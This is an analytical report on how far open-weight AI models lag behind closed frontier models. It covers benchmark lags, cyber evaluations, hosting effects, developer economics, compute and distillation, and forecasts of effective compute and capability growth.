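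| Data up to | Source | Measure | Time lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months | 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 9 points |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | 4.4 months | Not given |
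| December 2026 | Raschka | Days to reach earlier frontier scores | 3.1 months | Not given |

The score gaps in the first two rows use a different scale from the one in the third, so a 9-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index is not necessarily larger than an 8-point gap on the ECI.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap corresponds to

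8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Yet Epoch's time lag for the same period is four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Epoch resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, even if it scores lower in the other 95%.

Such a rule could cut Kimi K2.6's measured lag by about half. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2, 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6, and other closed models overtook GPT-5.2 Pro on February 5, 2026. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the samples, Kimi K2.6's lag on April 23 would be 2.5 months instead of 5.1.

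Epoch also tried a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's. The average lag then rose to six months. The remaining difference from 6.9 months is small enough to come from rounding or from faster progress during the period. For instance, if closed models gained 16 points a year, they would take six months to build an 8-point lead.

The figures answer different questions:

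| Figure | Question |
|---|---|
| 8 points | How much higher do the best closed models score today? |
| 4 months | When were the best closed models last too close to today's best open model to call? |
| 6 months | When did the best closed models last score no higher than today's best open model? |
| 7 months | How long would open models take to reach today's closed level if they gained 14 points a year? |

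Six months is the better summary of the lag for most purposes. The 5% rule gives a shorter lag when the data are noisier, so an open model with few test results can appear closer to the frontier just because its score is uncertain. The conversion to seven months is also uncertain, because Epoch's 90% interval for the score gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6.0 to 9.4 months at the same rate.

The measured lags don't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, because open models haven't matched them yet. A study that averages only completed catch-ups also leaves out the slowest ones. For example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of the WeirdML benchmark, found that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1-preview on these unusual machine-learning tasks 11 months after OpenAI released it. An average of completed catch-ups would have omitted this lag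 of at least 11 months.

### Cybersecurity and furniture

Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test how well a model writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.3 matched the scores that closed models had reached on this index six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

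The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty.

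The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without human help. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Since Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best closed model at cyber tasks even when it was released, DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind. The lag of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open model.

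AISI has less confidence in the longer lag because it used few ranges. Also, a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep to a plan over such a long task. In 2025, AISI's internal tests put the cyber lag at six to ten months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the strongest open model at cyber tasks when it came out but still "significantly less capable" than the best closed US models. This is compatible with the short lag that AISI found, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, a lag of only four months, but the gap between its score and those of the best closed models already included those jumps.

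Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test asks questions about 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or by about 5 percentage points a month. With 60 independent questions, a score of 80% would have a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 5 percentage points

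That is about a month of progress. The real uncertainty is probably larger because photos of the same piece of furniture are not independent.

These results do not clearly show that open models are weaker at cyber tasks or visual reasoning than in general. A lag of six or seven months is much longer than Epoch's main estimate of four months but close to its strict estimate of six. Comparing lags across tasks requires the same definition of catching up for all of them.

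### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The owner of a private benchmark keeps most or all of its questions secret. In 2026, the researchers who run WeirdML compared the lag on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For most benchmarks, they set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model crossed it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview had. About 110 such measurements gave these lags:

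| Benchmarks | Examples | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine public | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, Terminal-Bench | 4–6 months |
| Eight private | FrontierMath, SimpleBench, ARC-AGI | 8–10 months |

The midpoint of the lag range for private benchmarks is 1.8 times the midpoint for public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. On AISI's cyber tests, however, the lag has shrunk since 2025.

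Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the researchers rejected a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it much earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled some of them.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily toward public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. If so, even the lag measured on private benchmarks may understate the true gap, because developers can still train on the general kinds of task those benchmarks contain.

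Hosting could also explain part of the difference. Sending secret benchmark questions to a developer's own service risks revealing them, so WeirdML, METR and Epoch's FrontierMath run open Chinese models through outside companies that promise not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes have bugs that make a model slightly worse, and the damage is hard to detect. Closed models run on their developers' or partners' systems, so bad hosting would mostly lower open models' scores.

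The private benchmarks also test different skills. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests are private, so the longer lag might reflect weaker reasoning rather than the secrecy of the questions. Some private questions have also not been fully secret. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's questions pass through closed developers' services during testing. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, the private benchmarks overstate the lag.

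Only three of the nine public benchmarks have results from a single evaluator that tested every model in a comparable way. The other six rely at least partly on scores from developers or outside contributors.

Two experiments could help separate the explanations. The first would measure the effect of hosting by running the same open model on a public benchmark through its developer's service and through several outside hosts. The second would measure the effect of training toward the test by running open and closed models, all on reliable hosts, on new questions written in the style of a public benchmark. If open models' scores fell more than closed models' between the public benchmark and the new questions, training toward the test would be the likely cause.

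Until someone runs such tests, it is reasonable to estimate that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks, and that the lag may be eight to ten months on unfamiliar tasks. The longer figure, from private benchmarks, is less certain because more of the possible errors affect it.

### Which version of the model runs

Even without bugs, two hosts may not offer the same model. A host can save memory by storing the weights with fewer bits, which can lower answer quality. Epoch's October 2025 table lists a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B separately from the standard one for this reason. Its May 2026 table lists DeepSeek-V3.2 from both DeepSeek and the host Fireworks but gives a single ECI score for the two, so readers can't tell whether the two versions differ.

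AISI also ran the open models through outside providers. It did not tune its setup to get the best out of the models, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. A determined user might therefore get closer to the frontier than the measured lag suggests.

Most users who run a model on their own machines face the opposite problem. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone requires

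1,560 / 288 = 5.4, or at least six chips

The software project vLLM calls for at least eight chips of this generation, and Mozilla's setup uses 64 or more. Mozilla also compared open models by the hardware they need. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The usual estimates of the lag describe models that run in large data centers, even though anyone can download the weights.

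### Judging a claim that open models have caught up

Small differences in percentage scores can hide large differences in capability. In July 2026, Mozilla put the average lead of closed models at 3.3 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. It had been 8.0 points in January 2024 and close to zero in February 2025. The ECI's scoring formula shows why such averages can mislead. Take Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which are 7.8 ECI points apart, and two benchmarks with a slope of 0.21:

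| Benchmark difficulty | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 (ARC-AGI) | 79% | 95% | 16 points |
| 125 (hypothetical easier test) | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 points |

Adding easy benchmarks to the average makes the lead look smaller even if neither model changes. A near-zero gap also doesn't prove that two models are equally useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, even though its release brought the gap Mozilla measured close to zero. That is probably an exaggeration. They consider the later GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 much more useful for coding and agentic work.

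Trend lines are another common source of premature claims. Dborin's *Prediction* (June 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin meant this as a warning, and when he repeated the analysis for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind.

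These questions cover the main ways in which a claim of parity can go wrong:

1. Can people download the weights yet? AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public.
2. Is the comparison with the best closed model available on that date? On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 was within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 but about four points behind the newer Opus 4.8.
3. Does "caught up" mean a higher score, or only a difference within the margin of error?
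4. Is the benchmark still difficult for both models? If both score above 95%, it can't measure much of a gap.
5. Does the result hold on private or newly written questions?
6. Who ran the tests, on which host, and with how many bits per weight? Scores that developers report for themselves need an independent check.
7. Do the tests include long tasks? On AISI's narrow tasks GLM-5.2 was four months behind, but on its cyber ranges the lag was almost seven.
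8. Can the intended users run the version that took the test, or would they need a smaller one?
9. Has an open model actually reached the closed level, or does the claim depend on extending a trend?

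## Explaining the lag and judging whether it will last

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag depends heavily on what a few of them can afford and choose to release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro as the top open model on the Artificial Analysis index in October. DeepSeek released a new version of V4.1 Flash the same month, and Z.ai publishes the GLM series. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Brand and Lambert consider Reflection's Beam 1.0 the strongest American model with a permissive license.

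Most leading US developers keep their best models closed, and some companies switch between open and closed releases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Alibaba announced the same month that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had promised this for its top series. Three months later, it offered Qwen4-Max Preview only by subscription and announced no plan to open it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. If the developer of the best open model switched to closed releases, the measured lag would grow even if its technology had not fallen behind.

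### Why developers give models away

Moonshot may publish its models' weights mainly because it is short of chips. It unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it could not serve them all. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve.

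Moonshot is also seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3. K3's license requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million. Moonshot may struggle to enforce the license, because the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers model weights.

Some companies profit from something other than the model. Tencent sells cloud services and offers DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models alongside its own, so it can earn money whichever model customers choose. Competition matters too, and Baidu cited DeepSeek's success when it gave up its closed policy for ERNIE 4.5.

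Chinese state media also promote open weights. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) contrasts them with a Western "oligopoly" and cites data from Hugging Face, the main download site, showing that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads. Despite official approval of open weights, Alibaba has closed its best model. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get permission before sharing frontier models abroad. The draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but Brand and Lambert note that the government could later use the same system to control releases.

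### What open weights cost in revenue

Six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the figures behind this comparison:

| Company | Annualized AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
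| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| Six companies | $11.0 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out some AI revenue. The four smaller companies, which depend most on their models, earn $4.6 billion, or 4.4% of the US total.

Low prices explain much of the difference. Chinese models cost an estimated $0.04 to $0.50 per task, compared with $2 to $4 for Claude. The research firm Rhodium Group cites these figures from Artificial Analysis in a study covered by Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). A low share of paying users is a weaker explanation. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid for them, similar to ChatGPT's 5%, but a standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs about $8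 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

Open weights help to keep prices low because any host can undercut the developer. On August 26, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hosts. Twelve competitors were selling the same model a day later. By September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model rose by 17%. Z.ai's own traffic therefore changed by a factor of

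(0.22 / 0.88) × 1.17 = 0.29

which matches the reported 70% fall. Similarly, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

DeepSeek can still make money at these prices. Epoch estimates a gross margin of 70% to 80% on access to its V4 models, because it runs them very efficiently. Z.ai's margin on the same kind of business was 24.6% in the first half of 2026.

Investors have made up for some of the missing revenue. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion in October. Still, the $27 billion would pay for only eight months of Anthropic's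 compute at its third-quarter rate.

### How long a lag should the compute gap cause?

Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap in national investment is smaller. Rhodium puts Chinese companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $139 billion in 2026 and US data center investment at about $800 billion, or 5.8 times as much. But the US figure also covers computing for many customers other than frontier developers.

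A rough calculation converts the compute gap into time. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, a developer with R times less reaches their present level after

ln R / ln G years

Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so G = 15. A tenfold gap then corresponds to

ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months

With efficiency growing 10 times a year, Ho's best guess, the answer is 7.1 months.

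The measured lag on public benchmarks is about five months, which at G = 15 is a gap of 15^(5/12) = 3.1 times. Open developers would then have to make up a factor of about 3.2 by using their compute better. On private benchmarks the lag is about nine months, or a gap of 7.6 times, which leaves a factor of only 1.3 to make up. The private results suggest that compute explains most of the lag and that other ways of catching up have helped little.

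The calculation uses a gap in total compute in place of a gap in training compute. Ho's figures for one pair of models suggest this is reasonable. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. But R1 crossed several benchmark thresholds only 4.3 months after o1-preview, so DeepSeek must have made up much of the gap in other ways.

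### Copying, hiring and distillation

Ho considers three ways to make up for a shortage of compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot.

Inventing new methods probably doesn't help developers with less compute catch up. A shortage of compute can push researchers toward efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Richer developers can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

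Copying can be fast. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers released reasoning models within months.

Even so, a developer that learned a rival's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Closed developers can also read the papers that open developers publish, and researchers move between the two in both directions. Ho therefore doubts that published research and staff moves give open developers much of an advantage.

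Distillation is a more promising explanation because it lets a developer benefit from a rival's expensive training run. Ho's evidence for the size of the gain is patchy. The Olmo 3 models outperformed the best open models of their size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of their training method. He concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, though probably not tenfold. That is enough to explain the factor of 3.2 implied by public benchmarks.

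The amount of data required is small. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert suggests that an exchange might contain 10,000 tokens. MiniMax's alleged share was at least 10 million exchanges, which would give

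10 million × 10,000 = 100 billion tokens

Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but that distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's progress fits his view, since the company kept the same pre-trained models for MiMo-V2.6 as for V2.5 and spent far more on reinforcement learning.

In June, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's performance and credits its own architectural changes.

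Some further evidence comes from Reuters, which examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train on the outputs of ChatGPT and other US models, as GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports. The US company Nvidia has also long relied on DeepSeek's models to train its open Nemotron series.

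The best evidence that distillation mattered comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, who say that better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Moonshot's work and helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. One source says Moonshot has started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, safeguards at two companies can't stop distillation while others sell access to models that are nearly as good.

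### Models the public can't fully use

Closed developers increasingly give different users different levels of access to their models. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations on September 3, 2026, before opening it to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. By November 17, Epoch AI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

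Comparisons with public models leave out the time a closed model spends inside the company. On August 7, OpenAI said that the unreleased Astra might reach its highest level of cyber risk, so a capable version existed at least 27 days before the rollout. Suppose an open model matches Astra on December 5. The lag since the rollout to selected organizations began is 93 days, but the lag since Astra's first known internal date is

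93 + 27 = 120 days

or more, because OpenAI had presumably trained the model before August 7. The score gap is also too small during those weeks, since it compares open models with whatever closed model is already on sale.

Open developers also hold back finished models, though usually for a shorter time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service 12 days before it published the weights. A fair comparison of what open and closed developers can build would use the dates they finished their models, but outsiders rarely know those dates.

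Restricting a closed model may not keep its abilities rare for long. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that in November a Moonshot model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cyber benchmark, although Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from its training. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Once developers publish such a model's weights, they can't withdraw them.

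Withholding a model also affects the lag by preventing rivals from distilling it. If closed developers kept their best models for themselves or a few trusted customers, rivals would have to train on the outputs of weaker ones.

### From data centers to home computers

A second lag separates the frontier from models that people can run on their own machines. On August 15, 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. That estimate is now more than a year old, and the best models have changed a great deal since then.

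The strongest open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are far too large for home use. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, which Brand and Lambert describe as strong for its size, can run on a powerful laptop. It has 120 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, so its weights take up about

120 billion × 0.5 bytes = 60 gigabytes

Distillation is one way to make small models more capable, but it works less well as the model shrinks. DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it show the loss:

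| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME mathematics | MATH | GPQA science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On the easier MATH test, the 7-billion-parameter model lost less than 5 percentage points, but on the science questions it lost 22. A claim that a home computer can match last year's frontier is therefore more convincing if it includes results from tests of broad knowledge. Ho warns that small distilled models often do well on selected benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Very small models can still be useful for a single job. Tencent, for example, has compressed a translation model to 440 megabytes, small enough to run offline on a phone.

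### Will the lag widen, hold or close?

The case for a wider lag rests on compute. At the growth rate used above, each doubling of the gap in effective compute adds

ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years, or 3.1 months

New US rules could widen that gap. Since November 19, companies have needed a license to give Chinese developers large amounts of advanced computing power in data centers outside the United States. The threshold is about 750 H100s' worth, which would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot prefers overseas providers, and a person familiar with its operations says that losing them completely could increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

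Slower releases lengthen the lag. If a model is L months behind when it comes out and remains the best open model for P months, the average lag over that period is L + P/2. With L = 3, increasing P from 6 to 12 raises the average from 6 months to 9. Other developers may release a better model in the meantime, so a delay at Moonshot alone needn't lengthen the lag. A long gap between record-setting open models from any developer would be a sign that the lag is growing. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release Kimi K4 in January 2027, but the same source expects it around the middle of the year if overseas computing is cut off.

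Closed developers may also pull ahead by using their best models to speed up their own research. Ho thought in April that this effect was noticeable at most but likely to grow.

The lag could instead hold steady if both groups keep expanding at similar rates. Ho thinks the compute gap has not changed much so far, which would explain why the lag has been fairly stable. Rhodium expects Chinese infrastructure investment to grow 39% to about $193 billion in 2027, close to the 42% growth that analysts expect for large US cloud companies. However, frontier developers' compute spending is growing faster, tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Z.ai and MiniMax are public companies, so their accounts can show whether their compute spending keeps pace. If it only doubles in a year while Anthropic's quadruples, the ratio between them doubles.

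To close the lag, open developers would need a new source of compute or a method that helps them more than it helps their rivals. Chinese chips might eventually provide the compute. The delivery company Meituan has trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on domestic hardware, according to Fortune (2026). But Epoch AI reviewed more than 1,600 job postings and found that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia. If a major model trained on Chinese chips set an open-weight record, that would be much stronger evidence that the chips can provide the compute than a model's parameter count is.

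Tools might also reduce the advantage of larger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, Claude Opus 5 led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 56.3 to 36.8 without tools. With search and code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6. DeepSeek still trailed on some professional work. In GDPx, a test of tasks in fields such as finance and law that SemiAnalysis published on November 2, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12%, V4.1 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%. If an open model reached 12% by early March 2027, it would be about four months behind that published result, which would be a short lag for such demanding work.

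The measured lag could also shrink because closed developers delay their releases. An analyst can distinguish this from real catching up by checking whether open models' scores are rising faster than before. If they are not, the lag is shrinking because the public frontier has slowed.

The lag looks more likely to hold steady or widen than to shrink in 2027, because the new restrictions affect both compute and distillation. Ho also thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. He is much less certain about later years, since China could produce more of its own chips and export rules could change.

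## Combining the inputs into a forecast

Growth accounting splits the growth of effective compute into growth in training compute and in efficiency. A forecaster projects each part separately, multiplies them, and converts the result into an estimate of capability. Because the growth rates cover different years, the forecaster first needs to check them against each other.

### Checking the growth rates

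Epoch AI's current growth rates are 3.5 times a year for training cost and 1.49 times a year for computing power per dollar. Multiplying them implies that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, or 4.8 times with the older series for computing power per dollar, which grew 37% a year. Both results are close to the measured trend of 5 times a year even though the series cover different years, but the check is too rough to confirm an exact rate.

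Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) did the same multiplication in May 2025 with the rates then available, and got

2.6 × 1.35 = 3.5 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, the higher spending rate accounts for three-quarters of the difference between 3.5 and 5.2, so spending is the first number to check when two such forecasts disagree.

### Compute against chip supply

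Training compute grows 5 times a year and the computing power of chips sold 2.5 times, so the largest run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year. That can't continue for long. The date when the share reaches one developer's limit depends on six assumptions:

1. The largest run at the end of 2025 used 10^27 FLOP. This extends the trend from Grok 4, and no published estimate confirms it.
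2. The run lasts 100 days at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, so it needs 293,000 H100e.
3. The world had 16.5 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. This counts every chip sold by September and allows a quarter for installation. The run's share is then 1.8%.
4. The developer has the same share of the world's chips as OpenAI had then, 10.6%, and its share stays constant.
5. It can use half of its chips for one run, or 5.3% of the world's total.
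6. The stock of working chips grows 2.5 times a year, like sales.

The number of years until the run reaches the limit is

log2 (5.3 / 1.8) = 1.6

which means the summer of 2027. Because the share doubles every year, an error of a factor of 2 in the starting figures moves the date by a year.

| Change to one assumption | Date when the run reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None | Summer 2027 |
| Utilization of 20%, as reinforcement learning might cause | Summer 2026 |
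| Runs of 200 days | Summer 2028 |
| All of the developer's chips in one run | Summer 2028 |
| Chip supply grows 3.3 times a year | Summer 2028 |
| Training compute grows 3.5 times a year | Spring 2029 |

A developer can also postpone the limit by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. The five leading developers did this in 2025, when their combined capacity grew 4.2-fold. If they kept up that pace while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have every working AI chip before the end of 2027.

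On the same assumptions, the largest run in January 2028 would need 7.3 million H100e, about twice the 3.7 million that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion data center by then. The developer would therefore have to train across several sites or for longer.

Growth in training compute, now 5 times a year, will therefore probably slow in 2027 or 2028 unless chip supply grows faster. Compute could still grow 2.5 times a year after that, in line with supply.

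### Multiplying by algorithmic progress

With training compute growing 5 times a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year if algorithmic progress is 3 times a year, and 50-fold if it is 10 times, Anson Ho's best guess. After three years, effective compute will have grown 3,375-fold in the first case and 125,000-fold in the second, a 37-fold difference. If training compute grew 2.5 times a year instead of 5, either total would fall by a factor of only 8.

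The published intervals differ even more. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, while Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress is 2 to 50. Suppose the two errors are independent and the logarithm of each rate follows a normal distribution. The standard deviations of the logarithms are then 0.12 and 1.26, and algorithmic progress accounts for

1.26² / (1.26² + 0.12²) = 99%

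of the variance in the growth of effective compute. The interval for training compute describes the past trend, so it leaves out the risk of a future slowdown. Even so, algorithmic progress is by far the larger uncertainty.

### Double counting when efficiency depends on scale

Multiplying the two rates ignores the fact that some methods save more compute in larger runs. A simple way to include this is

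A = B × C^s

E = A × C = B × C^(1+s)

B is the efficiency that comes from new methods alone, and s measures how strongly efficiency depends on scale. The MIT comparison of transformers with older networks gave s = 0.39, although that figure relies on small experiments. When training compute grows fivefold, scale alone then raises efficiency by a factor of

5^0.39 = 1.9

If an analyst measures efficiency growth of 3 times a year, and a factor of 1.9 of that comes from increased scale, new methods contributed only 3 / 1.9 = 1.6. Effective compute still grew 15-fold (5 × 3), but compute growth was responsible for a factor of 9.4 of that, not 5, because it also raised efficiency. A forecaster who multiplies by another 1.9 to account for scale would count the same gain twice and get 28 instead of 15.

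Even without that mistake, a simple multiplication gives the wrong answer when compute growth changes:

| Growth of training compute | Simple multiplication | With s = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 15× | 15× |
| 2.5× a year | 7.5× | 5.7× |
| None | 3× | 1.6× |

The correction may be too large for current models. Nearly all are already transformers, so the gain from replacing older networks should no longer appear in new measurements. Mixture-of-experts designs may still save more as compute grows, but nobody has a reliable value of s for the next few years.

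### From effective compute to capability

To forecast capability, an analyst needs to know how much a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth on the ECI. The usual assumption is that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year over that period, a tenfold increase was worth

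14 / log10 15 = 11.9 points

If it grew 50-fold, a tenfold increase was worth only 8.2 points. These conversion rates give the following forecasts:

| Growth of training compute | ECI points a year, algorithms 3× | ECI points a year, algorithms 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 2.5× a year | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| None | 5.7 | 8.2 |

Algorithmic progress is the main source of uncertainty in effective compute, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the capability forecast while compute and algorithms both stay on trend. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress means effective compute grew faster, but also that each tenfold increase in it improved capabilities less, and the two effects cancel out. The estimate matters more the further compute departs from its trend. The table ignores scale dependence, which would make a compute slowdown hold back capabilities more.

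Because of the same cancellation, it's impossible to tell from steady growth of 14 points a year which input produced it. Training compute growth of 5 times and algorithmic progress of 3 times multiply to 15, but so do 1.5 times and 10 times. Telling these cases apart requires training compute figures for the leading models of 2026, which nobody has published.

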